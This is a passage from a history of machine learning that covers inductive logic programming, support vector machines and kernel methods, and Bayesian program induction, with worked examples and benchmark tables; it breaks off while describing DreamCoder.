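Stephen Muggleton's Progol, from 1995, limits its search by starting from a single positive example and building the most specific rule that explains it, called the bottom clause. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with a red square, given the background knowledge that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause has four conditions: the object is red, a square, a rectangle and a polygon. Progol can ignore every rule that mentions blue things or triangles, which leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of conditions.

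Progol starts with the most general candidate rule and adds conditions until it finds the rule that scores best on all the examples. It then sets aside the positive examples that this rule covers and starts again from one that remains. Muggleton called the method inverse entailment because it works back from an example to a rule that would entail it.

Progol has trouble learning recursive definitions, which refer to themselves. For example, the last letter of a one-letter word is that letter, and the last letter of a longer word is the last letter of what remains after removing the first. These two rules work for words of any length, but Progol learns one rule at a time, so it needs suitable examples for each.

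Metagol, a later system from Muggleton and colleagues, can learn such definitions. Its method, meta-interpretive learning, relies on templates called metarules. One template is:

P(A, B) if Q(A, C) and R(C, B)

In this template, P, Q and R stand for predicates still to be found. Metagol first tries to prove that Ann is a grandparent of Cy from known facts and rules. When that fails, it sets P to "grandparent" and looks for a Q that links Ann to someone. "Parent" links her to Ben. It then looks for an R that links Ben to Cy, and "parent" works again. The completed template is the grandparent rule. If the finished program covers a negative example, Metagol goes back and tries other choices.

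Metagol can also invent predicates. If the background knowledge has only "mother" and "father", a definition of "grandparent" needs four rules, one for each combination. Metagol reduces this to three rules by inventing a predicate that means "parent", though it gives it a label such as "grandparent_1", and using it to define "grandparent". Cropper and Dumančić also describe a 2014 experiment with 17 text-editing tasks, in which Metagol reused programs from easier tasks in harder ones. It could not solve three of the tasks without this reuse.

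Cropper and Morel's system Popper, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, learns from failed hypotheses. In their example, it searches eight candidate programs for one that returns the last letter of a word. The positive examples are "laura" giving a and "penelope" giving e, and the negatives are "emma" giving m and "james" giving e. Popper first tries taking the first letter. This misses both positive examples, so Popper removes two other candidates that only add conditions to it. Next it tries the second letter, which wrongly gives m for "emma", so it removes two candidates that combine this rule with another. The third program, which reverses the word and takes the first letter, works. Popper ruled out four of the eight candidates without testing them.

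*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends the idea by finding which part of a failed program caused the failure, so Popper can rule out other programs that would fail for the same reason. This can drastically cut learning times. Cropper and Morel found that Popper could beat earlier ILP systems on accuracy and speed, but they tested it on toy games, robot strategies and list-processing problems, which are much tidier than most data outside a laboratory.

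### What the field promised

Muggleton founded ILP in 1991 at the intersection of machine learning and knowledge representation. Its proponents said it would learn from few examples, use what experts already knew, and give results that people could read. In 1994 Ashwin Srinivasan and colleagues argued that a scientific theory must be "understandable and open to critical analysis" as well as fit the data.

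The case for using ILP on small data sets was strong. Cropper and Dumančić note that ILP systems can often learn from a single example, whereas neural networks trained to add ten-digit numbers could handle 20-digit numbers but did badly on 100-digit ones. That comparison matters less now that language models can write short programs, which also work on inputs of any length. There is also some evidence that the rules ILP systems learn are readable. In a 2018 experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people understood a concept better after seeing the rules an ILP system had learned.

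None of this shows whether ILP would predict better than its rivals. In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) tested the bolder conjecture that, where data naturally take the form of connected parts, ILP would significantly outperform simpler methods that depend on features chosen in advance. Chemistry was a good test because a molecule is a set of atoms joined by bonds.

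### The mutagenesis experiments

The task was to predict which of 230 nitro compounds cause genetic mutations. These compounds occur in car exhaust and industrial chemistry, and some of the highly mutagenic ones cause cancer. Earlier researchers had fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of a few features, to 188 of the compounds and left out the other 42, for which regression worked poorly.

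The regression used two general chemical properties and two yes-or-no features that chemists had devised for these compounds. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same four features to a small neural network and to a classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. Progol received the two general properties and a list of each molecule's atoms and bonds, but not the chemists' features. In a second run, it also received definitions of basic structures such as benzene rings. The researchers measured accuracy on compounds held back from training.

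| Method | Accuracy on 188 compounds | Accuracy on 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Classification tree | 88% | 83% |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol with basic structures added | 88% | 83% |
| Always guessing the commoner class | 66% | 69% |

On the 188 compounds, Progol needed the added definitions to match the other methods. On the 42, it clearly did better than regression. It correctly classified seven compounds that regression got wrong and made no errors that regression avoided. But the classification tree did as well as Progol. The tree still scored 83% on these compounds when Srinivasan and colleagues removed the chemists' special features, so the result doesn't show that this task needed rules about molecular structure.

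The researchers accepted that their conjecture had not held up and made the weaker claim that ILP performs comparably to feature-based methods when it has modest background knowledge. This result was still useful because Progol matched methods whose features specialists had designed specifically for this data set. The experiment shows little about large-scale learning, because the neural network had four inputs and fewer than 200 training examples.

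Progol stood out more for its rules than for its accuracy. For the 42 compounds it produced a single rule, based on a double bond attached to a five-membered ring. This was a new warning sign for mutagenicity, and chemists could suggest why the rule might be true. Progol also covered five compounds that were much less active than expected. The earlier researchers couldn't explain these compounds and so had given them their own special feature, but Progol placed them in a broader class defined by one energy level and a five-membered ring.

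ILP had some clearer successes elsewhere. According to the Imperial College Computational Bioinformatics Laboratory, Golem, an earlier ILP system, predicted the activity of untried drugs slightly more accurately than traditional statistical methods. Cropper and Dumančić also cite a 2018 study in which two ILP systems outperformed a support vector machine, a kernel method, at the card game bridge.

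### The Robot Scientist

ILP's most famous application is Adam, a laboratory robot that worked on yeast. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland et al., 2009) describes using Adam to look for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast had but could not match to the genes that encoded them. Adam proposed a gene for an enzyme, designed an experiment to test the proposal, grew the yeast and analysed the results. A typical experiment compared normal yeast with a strain that lacked the gene, with and without an added nutrient. If the gene did what Adam had proposed, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently.

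Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Another six were already in the scientific literature but missing from Adam's database. Of the remaining two, one failed to reach statistical significance and the other was probably wrong, because Adam's model of yeast left out a kind of regulation that could explain the result. The researchers then tested three of the proposed genes directly, using purified proteins, and confirmed all three. Only two of those were among the 12 new findings, so the evidence for the other ten was indirect.

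Cropper and Dumančić credit ILP with generating Adam's hypotheses, but Adam's own team describes a smaller role for it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team used Progol in Adam's early work, where it rediscovered known links between genes and enzymes. To generate the 20 later hypotheses, the software instead used a logical model of yeast to find enzymes with no known gene, looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched yeast's DNA for similar sequences. It used random forests, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to analyse how the yeast grew. Adam is therefore good evidence that a logical model can help to plan experiments, but weak evidence for learning rules by ILP.

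### Limits and replies

Real data contain mistakes, and the strict definition of ILP rejects a good rule because of one mislabelled example, so most systems relax the definition. Aleph, a popular successor to Progol, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. Errors in the background knowledge are harder to handle, since most systems treat every supplied fact as certain. Numbers are also difficult, because many newer systems first list every case to which a rule could apply, and there are infinitely many numbers. Popper avoids this by testing its rules in Prolog, a logic programming language that can do arithmetic directly.

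Raw images and speech are a more serious obstacle. An ILP system can learn rules about digits, but something else has to turn the handwriting into digits first. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette addressed this in 2018 with ∂ILP, a "differentiable" version of ILP. It starts with all the candidate rules and gives each a weight, instead of choosing one set. Facts can be partly true, with values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. This makes ∂ILP tolerant of ambiguous data, and it worked with images of handwritten digits. But the candidates have to be few enough to include all at once, so systems of this kind learn only very short programs, of perhaps two rules with two conditions each. In 2021 Wang-Zhou Dai and Muggleton instead built a system that learned a logic program while training a neural network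 to read the digits.

The need for suitable predicates is probably the main reason ILP isn't more widely used. Without a "parent" predicate or some way to invent one, a system may be unable to express the right rule. But each extra predicate enlarges the search, and Lavrac (1999) warned that irrelevant background knowledge makes learning slower and less accurate. Users also have to restrict the form of the rules, for instance by choosing Metagol's templates. Cropper and Dumančić concede that Metagol is "almost useless" without suitable templates, and that people often need a PhD in ILP to use ILP tools. ILP therefore still has a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, although people now have to supply the vocabulary for the rules instead of the rules themselves.

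Researchers have recently turned to language models for help with that vocabulary. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used models to suggest meaningful names for predicates that ILP systems had left unnamed, so that "grandparent_1" might become "parent". The results on some hand-made rules were promising. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model for the harder task of inventing the predicates, and cites other 2026 work in which a model sets the restrictions on the form of the rules.

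ILP never took the lead by the standard of its 1996 conjecture. It kept a niche in problems with little data, a lot of structure and a need for readable answers, such as parts of drug design. In 2020, Cropper and Dumančić predicted that ILP could help fix the weaknesses of mainstream machine learning over the next decade. So far, work combining ILP with language models has mostly used the models to address ILP's own limitations.

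## Kernel methods and the support vector machine

Kernel methods, which grew out of a mathematical theory of learning, were more successful than inductive logic programming. From the late 1990s until 2012, many machine learning researchers preferred them to neural networks, and some stopped taking neural networks seriously.

The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine (SVM). Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, dates the theory behind it to the late 1960s and says that it stayed purely theoretical until the 1990s. Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, recalls how it became a working program at Bell Labs. In about 1991 her husband, Bernhard Boser, had three months left there and spent them programming a method for separating two classes that Vapnik had invented in the 1960s. When Vapnik suggested extending it by multiplying features together, Guyon proposed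 a shortcut from another old algorithm. Vapnik resisted at first because that algorithm's inventors came from a competing team at the Moscow institute where he had worked, but Boser tried the shortcut and it worked. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) presented the result.

### From a separating line to a prediction formula

Suppose each example is a list of numbers, x, with a label, y, of +1 or −1. A linear classifier calculates

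f(x) = w · x + b

and predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The dot product w · x multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. With two numbers per example, the points where f(x) = 0 form a straight line between the classes.

Many lines can usually separate the training examples. SVM training picks the one with the widest margin, the gap between the line and the nearest examples on either side. If (1, 1) has the label −1 and (3, 3) has the label +1, that line runs halfway between them, with w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. This gives f = −1 at the first point and f = +1 at the second. Another +1 example at (4, 4) would not move the line, because it lies outside the gap. The line depends only on the nearest examples, which are called the support vectors.

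Real classes often overlap, so no line separates them perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by allowing violations at a price, an arrangement known as a soft margin. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side of its edge of the gap. A small ‖w‖, the length of w, means a wide margin. The user chooses C, and a larger C buys fewer violations with a narrower margin.

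A straight line is still a severe restriction. Suppose a room is comfortable at 20 degrees and uncomfortable at 10 and 30. No single cut-off separates the comfortable temperature from the other two. Let x be the temperature's difference from 20 in tens of degrees, so the examples are −1, 0 and 1. If the classifier can also use x², a single cut-off is enough, because x² is 0 for the comfortable temperature and 1 for the other two.

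The kernel trick gives the classifier such extra features without calculating them. The training method uses examples only through their dot products, so a kernel k can take the place of the dot product. The kernel k(x, z) = (xz + 1)², for instance, equals the dot product of two lists that contain x² and a multiple of x. The SVM's prediction is then

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are zero for every example that is not a support vector. For the three rooms, with +1 for uncomfortable, the weights are 1, 2 and 1, and b is −1:

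f(x) = (1 − x)² − 2 + (1 + x)² − 1 = 2x² − 1

This is negative when x lies between about −0.71 and 0.71, so the SVM predicts comfort between about 13 and 27 degrees.

Kernels save a great deal of computation on images. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, which can be multiplied together in about 16 billion ways using up to four at a time. Computing the kernel (x · z + 1)⁴ for two images takes all of these products into account with 784 multiplications, some additions and a fourth power.

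### What theory offered

SVM training finds the weights by maximising

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with each αᵢ between 0 and C, and with the weights of the two classes adding up to the same total. With a valid kernel, this expression has no lesser peaks on which a program could get stuck, so two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings get the same classifier. Neural networks offered no such assurance. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, a physics paper from the period, gave this as a reason to consider SVMs as an alternative.

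The theory also put limits on the error an SVM would make on new data. Part of the theory rests on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that the classifiers can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points works. In a square, for example, no line can separate two opposite corners from the other two. Lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3. For linear classifiers with d features, the VC dimension is d + 1, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

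With 16 billion features and 60,000 examples, such a classifier could fit any labels, so that number gives no guarantee of accuracy on new examples. Vapnik's answer was to require a margin, a minimum distance M between the boundary and every example. If all the examples fit in a ball of radius R, the VC dimension is then at most R²/M² + 1. With R = 10 and M = 1, that is 101, however many features there are.

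Counting support vectors gives another guarantee. Removing an example that is not a support vector and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so the new classifier still gets that example right. Only support vectors can become errors when left out. An SVM that separates 10,000 examples with 300 support vectors should therefore make errors on no more than about 3% of new cases, on average, provided they come from the same source as the training data.

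Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, called the field "one of the most beautifully developed branches of artificial intelligence". In nuclear physics, *Application Of Support Vector Machines To Global Prediction Of Nuclear Properties* praised the SVM as a "generic and principled way to control model complexity", whereas designers of neural networks relied on rules of thumb and trial and error. But SVM users also needed some trial and error, because they had to choose a kernel without knowing which one would suit the task. *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) lists this choice as one of the method's main problems. The theory guaranteed the best boundary for a given kernel, but a poor kernel could still give poor results.

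### The cost of comparing every pair

The training formula contains a kernel value for every pair of examples. A table of these values, the kernel matrix, grows with the square of the data set:

| Data set | Training examples | Entries in the kernel matrix | Memory at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3.6 billion | about 14 GB |
| ImageNet contest | 1.2 million | 1.44 trillion | about 5.8 TB |

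Storing each pair only once would halve these figures. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had 60 million parameters, which take up about 240 MB regardless of the number of training images.

John Platt's sequential minimal optimisation, from 1998, avoids storing the whole table by adjusting two weights at a time and calculating kernel values as it needs them. This solves the memory problem, but training time still tends to grow with somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of examples. ImageNet has 20 times as many examples as MNIST, so training on it would take roughly 400 to 8,000 times as long.

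Other researchers approximated the kernel. In the Nyström method, which Christopher Williams and Matthias Seeger brought to kernel machines in 2001, a program compares each example with only a sample of the others. With a sample of 10,000, the ImageNet table shrinks to 12 billion entries, or 48 GB. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht eliminated comparisons between examples. They generated random features whose dot products approximate the kernel values, then trained an ordinary linear classifier on those features. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Both methods lose accuracy if they use too few sampled examples or random features.

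Prediction also took a lot of computation, because the formula has a term for every support vector. Burges and Schölkopf noted in 1996 that SVMs classified digits much more slowly than neural networks. They replaced the support vectors with a much smaller set of artificial ones, and the new classifier ran 22 times faster than the original SVM.

### Handwritten digits and a wager

Bell Labs was well placed to make a fair comparison, because Vapnik worked in the same group as Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks there. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which Vapnik co-wrote, compared the group's methods on the MNIST digits.

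| Method | Error on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar examples) | 2.4% |
| SVM with a fourth-degree kernel | 1.1% |
| LeNet-4, a convolutional network | 1.1% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

The SVM's 1.1% error rate was impressive because nothing in the method was specific to images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the dot products between images, so the SVM's results would stay the same. A convolutional network would do much worse on the shuffled images, because it is designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related.

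Burges and Schölkopf then gave an SVM some of that knowledge by adding copies of its support vectors, shifted by a pixel, to the training data, which cut its error from 1.4% to 1.0%. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf reached 0.56% on MNIST with an SVM, the lowest error anyone had reported. Patrice Simard and colleagues took the record back for convolutional networks in 2003, with an error of 0.4%. LeCun is therefore nearly right when he says in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that convolutional networks always held the best MNIST scores, with SVMs very close behind.

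In 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the group, made two bets about neural networks. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, explaining why large neural networks worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that there would not, but added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large neural networks like those of 1995.

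Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to popularise the standard method for training multi-layer networks, told students in a 2012 online course that both men had been wrong. There was no satisfactory theory by 2000, and people went on using the networks without one. Neural networks remained in use even in fields that had adopted SVMs. *Support Vector Machines in High Energy Physics* (2008) described them as common in data analysis and advised physicists that replacing a neural network that worked well with an SVM would probably not improve their results. Vapnik's bet is useful evidence because he was the approach's leading theorist and his prediction had a deadline. The prediction failed seven years before the ImageNet result that made neural networks dominant.

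### The years in which neural networks were written off

Vapnik was closer to the truth about academic fashion. In the podcast interview series *Machine Learning*, LeCun told Mitchell that kernel methods and Bayesian networks had made neural networks a "topic of mockery". For about five years from 1996, LeCun worked mainly on compressing scanned documents. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, turned down a workshop on neural networks that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had proposed under the new name "deep learning". The three researchers held it unofficially, and hundreds of people came.

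The resistance lasted longer in computer vision. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper on labelling each pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. Their convolutional network had the best results and was fifty times faster than the closest competing method, but all three reviewers rejected the paper. LeCun recalls that one asked why anybody would learn features that could be designed by hand.

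In a talk for an award that honoured the 2007 paper on random features, Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the same attitude, a preference for methods with proofs, had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

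Neural networks worked well on digits. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to process checks, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the same article says that attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex images went badly. A University of Toronto presentation on the history of the field says that other methods worked better on the modest data sets of the 1990s. A researcher in 2000 with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer therefore had practical as well as theoretical reasons to choose an SVM. The mistake was to assume that comparisons made on small data sets would also hold on large ones.

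### ImageNet, 2010 to 2012

Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet project provided the large dataset, with 14 million images compared with 9,000 in her earlier collection, Caltech 101. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk helped label the ImageNet images over two years. The annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. Its usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

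| Contest entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | Hand-designed features and SVMs | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner | Hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | Hand-designed features and linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 winner, AlexNet | Convolutional networks | 15.3% |

AlexNet's error was 16.4% without extra training images from the rest of ImageNet. The other entries used features devised by experts, such as counts of the edge directions in each small patch of a picture. The SVMs in the winning entries of 2010 and 2011 were linear, because a full kernel matrix was infeasible with so many images, so the teams calculated very long lists of features directly. The leading SVM teams therefore largely stopped using the kernel trick, and most of their progress came from better hand-designed features.

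Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Hinton told Mitchell that prominent opponents such as Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman conceded when they saw the results, which he said almost never happens in science. In LeCun's account, the main computer vision conference went from rejecting papers that used neural networks in 2012 to accepting only papers that used them by 2014.

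*Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (KDnuggets, 2015) reports a discussion in which Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's impressive practical results but said that it had the flavour of brute force. He associated brute force with the devil and cleverness with God.

### Why the kernel machines lost

In course slides that Bochman (2017) reproduces in *Deep Neural Networks*, Hinton said that neural networks failed in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and the networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. He rejected the usual explanation, that the networks could not make good use of several layers.

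AlexNet's history supports this. Its design differed little from that of LeCun's 1990s networks, but it had 60 million parameters, while a LeCun network of 1998 had 60,000. It trained on the contest's 1.2 million images, about 130 times as many as Caltech 101 had in total. Graphics cards made training hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor of 2012 would have, and ordinary processors had become much faster since 1995. Some newer techniques also helped, including dropout, which switches off random units during training and improved the result by about one percentage point, by Hinton's estimate.

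Speech recognition gives a further check, because researchers in that field already had millions of labelled examples. Neural networks moved ahead there in 2009, three years before ImageNet, and did not always need more data than the older method, which used mixtures of bell curves instead of kernels. In a table from *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the course slides of Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, a deep network trained on 309 hours of telephone conversations got 18.5% of words wrong. The older method got 27.4% wrong with the same data and needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

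SVM users had more data and faster computers too, so these can't fully explain why SVMs fell behind. Hinton also pointed out that an SVM does not learn its features. He called it a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, the single-layer network of the 1950s. The kernel fixes the features in advance, and training adjusts only one layer of weights on top of them. In effect, the SVM compares a new picture as a whole with stored training pictures. With a simple kernel on pixels, two photographs of the same cat in different positions may look less alike than a cat and a dog in the same position. A deep network can learn in its early layers which differences to ignore, and extra data improves those layers too. This outcome fits Sutton's argument for general methods that use more computation.

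### Kernels as a theory of neural networks

In 2018, researchers returned to kernels as a way to understand neural networks, which had outperformed kernel methods. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler defined the neural tangent kernel of two inputs as the dot product of two gradients, one for each input. Each gradient lists how quickly the network's output for that input changes as each parameter increases.

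The kernel measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for another. In the car model, the formula w × weight + b has the gradient (weight, 1), with weight in thousands of pounds. The kernel of a 3,000-pound car with itself is therefore 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and with a 4,000-pound car it is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The single training step on the 3,000-pound car raised its predicted fuel economy from 0 to 4 and the prediction for a 4,000-pound car from 0 to 1.2 × 4 + 0.4 = 5.2. These two changes are in the same ratio as the kernel values, 10 to 13.

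In an ordinary neural network this kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with suitable starting weights, it stays fixed as the layers become infinitely wide. Training such a network to minimise squared error is then equivalent to a kernel method with a single optimum. This explained how gradient descent could reliably succeed in at least one kind of very large network.

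Researchers could also calculate the kernel exactly and test it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reached 77% accuracy with the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, about six percentage points below the matching finite network. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues reached 90% with a related kernel, while the corresponding trained network reached 96%. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2% with a pure kernel method. They added altered copies of the images to make the training set 20 times larger, and used many processors to handle the resulting matrix. Networks that first train on larger image collections exceed 99%.

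The most likely reason for the gap is that an infinitely wide network of this type hardly changes its internal features during training. It therefore shares the limitation Hinton saw in SVMs. The theory precisely describes a simplified network that lacks much of what makes real networks successful.

Some recent kernel methods do learn features. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published the recursive feature machine in 2024. It repeatedly fits a kernel predictor, measures which combinations of inputs affect the predictions most, and rescales the data so that differences in those combinations count for more in the next fit. A 2025 version called xRFM had the best overall results in a comparison with 31 other methods on 100 regression data sets, where the task was to predict a number from data in a table. The idea behind both methods came from studying how neural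 networks learn features.

### Where kernels are still preferred

Hinton recommended SVMs or Gaussian processes for noisy data with fewer than about 100 features and a fairly simple structure. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022), a review for ecologists, says SVMs were the most common method for classifying images in ecology before deep learning, partly because they needed relatively little training data.

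A Gaussian process is a kernel method that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The range is narrow near the training examples and widens away from them. This is useful when each example is expensive to obtain. A chemist who has run 50 experiments can use a Gaussian process to choose the next one, either where the predicted yield is high or where the prediction is very uncertain. The kernel matrix has only 2,500 entries, so the computation is fast. Geologists use the same mathematics, under the name kriging, to estimate how much ore lies between drill holes.

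The case for kernels on small image datasets is less clear. Arora and colleagues found in 2020 that a neural tangent kernel beat a standard deep network by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 640 training images. But when Shankar and colleagues compared kernels with networks of matching design, also on small datasets, the networks performed better.

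## Bayesian program induction

Even after deep networks took over image recognition in 2012, they needed many examples of each new category, whereas a person often needs only one. A group of cognitive scientists focused on this weakness. Their alternative was Bayesian program induction, in which learning means searching for a short program that explains the examples. Like inductive logic programming, it produces explicit rules that people can read, but the rules can be programs of any kind, and it uses probability theory to choose between them.

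### Scoring programs by length and fit

Ray Solomonoff published a formal theory of the idea in 1964. Each hypothesis is a program, and its prior probability (its probability before the learner sees any data) halves with every extra bit of length. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with the likelihood, which is the probability that the program would produce the data:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × 2^(−length in bits)

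Suppose someone draws numbers at random from a hidden set, and the first four are 16, 8, 2 and 64. One program generates the powers of two from 2 to 64, a set of 6 numbers. Another generates the even numbers up to 100, a set of 50. Both fit the data, but the first gives this sequence a probability of (1/6)⁴ and the second (1/50)⁴, a ratio of about 4,800. If the powers-of-two program is 4 bits longer, its prior probability is 2⁴ = 16 times smaller, so the posterior odds in its favour are about 300 to 1.

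After the first number alone, the ratio would be 8.3 and the odds would still favour the even numbers by about two to one. The second number turns the odds against the even numbers. The approach can learn from so little data because a narrow hypothesis that keeps fitting the examples quickly becomes more probable than a broad one.

The same formula discourages memorising. A program that just lists 2, 8, 16 and 64 makes the data about five times more likely than the powers-of-two program does. But it has to spell out four arbitrary numbers, and if that makes it even three bits longer, it scores lower than the other program.

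A program's length depends on the programming language, however. The powers-of-two program is short only if the language makes multiplication or powers easy to express, so whoever designs the language also chooses the inductive bias. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier systems nearly always needed a language that experts had built for one domain, and usually a hand-designed search method too. Without these, the search was impractical, because the number of possible programs doubles with every added bit of length. Solomonoff's theory defines the best answer but gives no practical way to find it.

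### Learning a character from one example

The best-known success is a model that learned handwritten characters, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They called the method Bayesian program learning (BPL). To test it, they collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with images and recordings of the pen movements.

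BPL represents a character as a small program for moving a pen. Its parts are strokes, which begin when the pen touches the paper and end when it lifts. Brief pauses divide a stroke into sub-strokes, and these come from a library of basic movements. Relations determine where each stroke begins, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or somewhere along it. To invent a character, the model picks a number of strokes, picks sub-strokes for each and joins the strokes with relations. To draw an example, it runs the program with small random changes to the movements and the overall shape, then simulates the ink. The probability of the whole process is a product:

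P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

To recognize a character, the model runs this process backwards. Given one image, a fast procedure proposes ways someone could have drawn it, each expressed as a program, and the model refines and keeps the five most probable. It then adjusts these programs to fit a new image. If one of them explains both images well, the images probably show the same character.

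In the main test, people and programs received one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. The programs had first trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, built for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| BPL without learned variation between drawings | 11.0% |
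| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Direct comparison of the images | 38.8% |

When the models were trained on only five alphabets, BPL's error rate rose slightly, to 4.3% on one selection of alphabets and 4.0% on another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. The two reduced versions of BPL in the table show that its advantage came from the parts the theory required, since removing either part left it no better than the Siamese network.

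Lake and colleagues also ran visual Turing tests. A judge saw nine drawings of a new character by people and nine by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. Judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When BPL invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. This rose to 59% when they watched films of the characters being drawn, so BPL's order and direction of strokes were not always convincing.

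These results are strong on the measure for which the researchers had promoted the approach. But BPL had an advantage in the comparison, because it learned from the pen recordings while the neural networks learned only from images. BPL's programs also had to fit a template that the researchers had set in advance, in which a character consists of strokes, sub-strokes and relations. That template is right for handwriting, but nobody has an equally good one for photographs of dogs.

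### What neural networks had matched by 2019

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews other researchers' work on the data set. Many had attempted one-shot classification, but they usually made it easier by having their networks distinguish characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and by creating extra training characters by rotating the existing ones. The prototypical network, a popular method, had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions. When Lake and colleagues retrained it on the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, and about 30% with five training alphabets.

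One network, the attentive recurrent comparator, had beaten BPL on characters from the same alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%. It compares two images by alternating between them. It needed four times as many training characters as BPL, plus randomly distorted copies. Without the extra characters and distorted copies, the lowest error rate for a neural network was 7.3%.

The other tasks had received less attention. Neural networks could produce good-looking characters when free to draw anything, and Lake and colleagues thought that task was within reach. New examples of a given character tended to vary too much or too little, and new characters for a given alphabet often came out blurred. The challenge was to do all five tasks together, and no new system had attempted that.

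The review also points out that the 2015 error rates, 3.3% for BPL and 4.5% for people, don't show that BPL was better. The participants had answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so 4.5% is an upper limit on human error.

By the standard its inventors set, BPL still led in 2019. But researchers with large training sets gained little by keeping to that standard, and most of them weren't trying to build systems that learn as a child does. The 2019 comparison also predates the large models that handle both images and text, so it doesn't show how well today's neural networks can handle a new character. Researchers debating how machines learn from few examples have since turned to harder puzzles.

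### DreamCoder

BPL left open how a system could acquire a suitable language for itself. Ellis and colleagues built DreamCoder to learn such a language. It starts with a general set of basic commands and 100 to 200 practice tasks in a domain, then repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the "wake" phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates which commands are likely to be useful for each task, and the search tries the most promising programs first.

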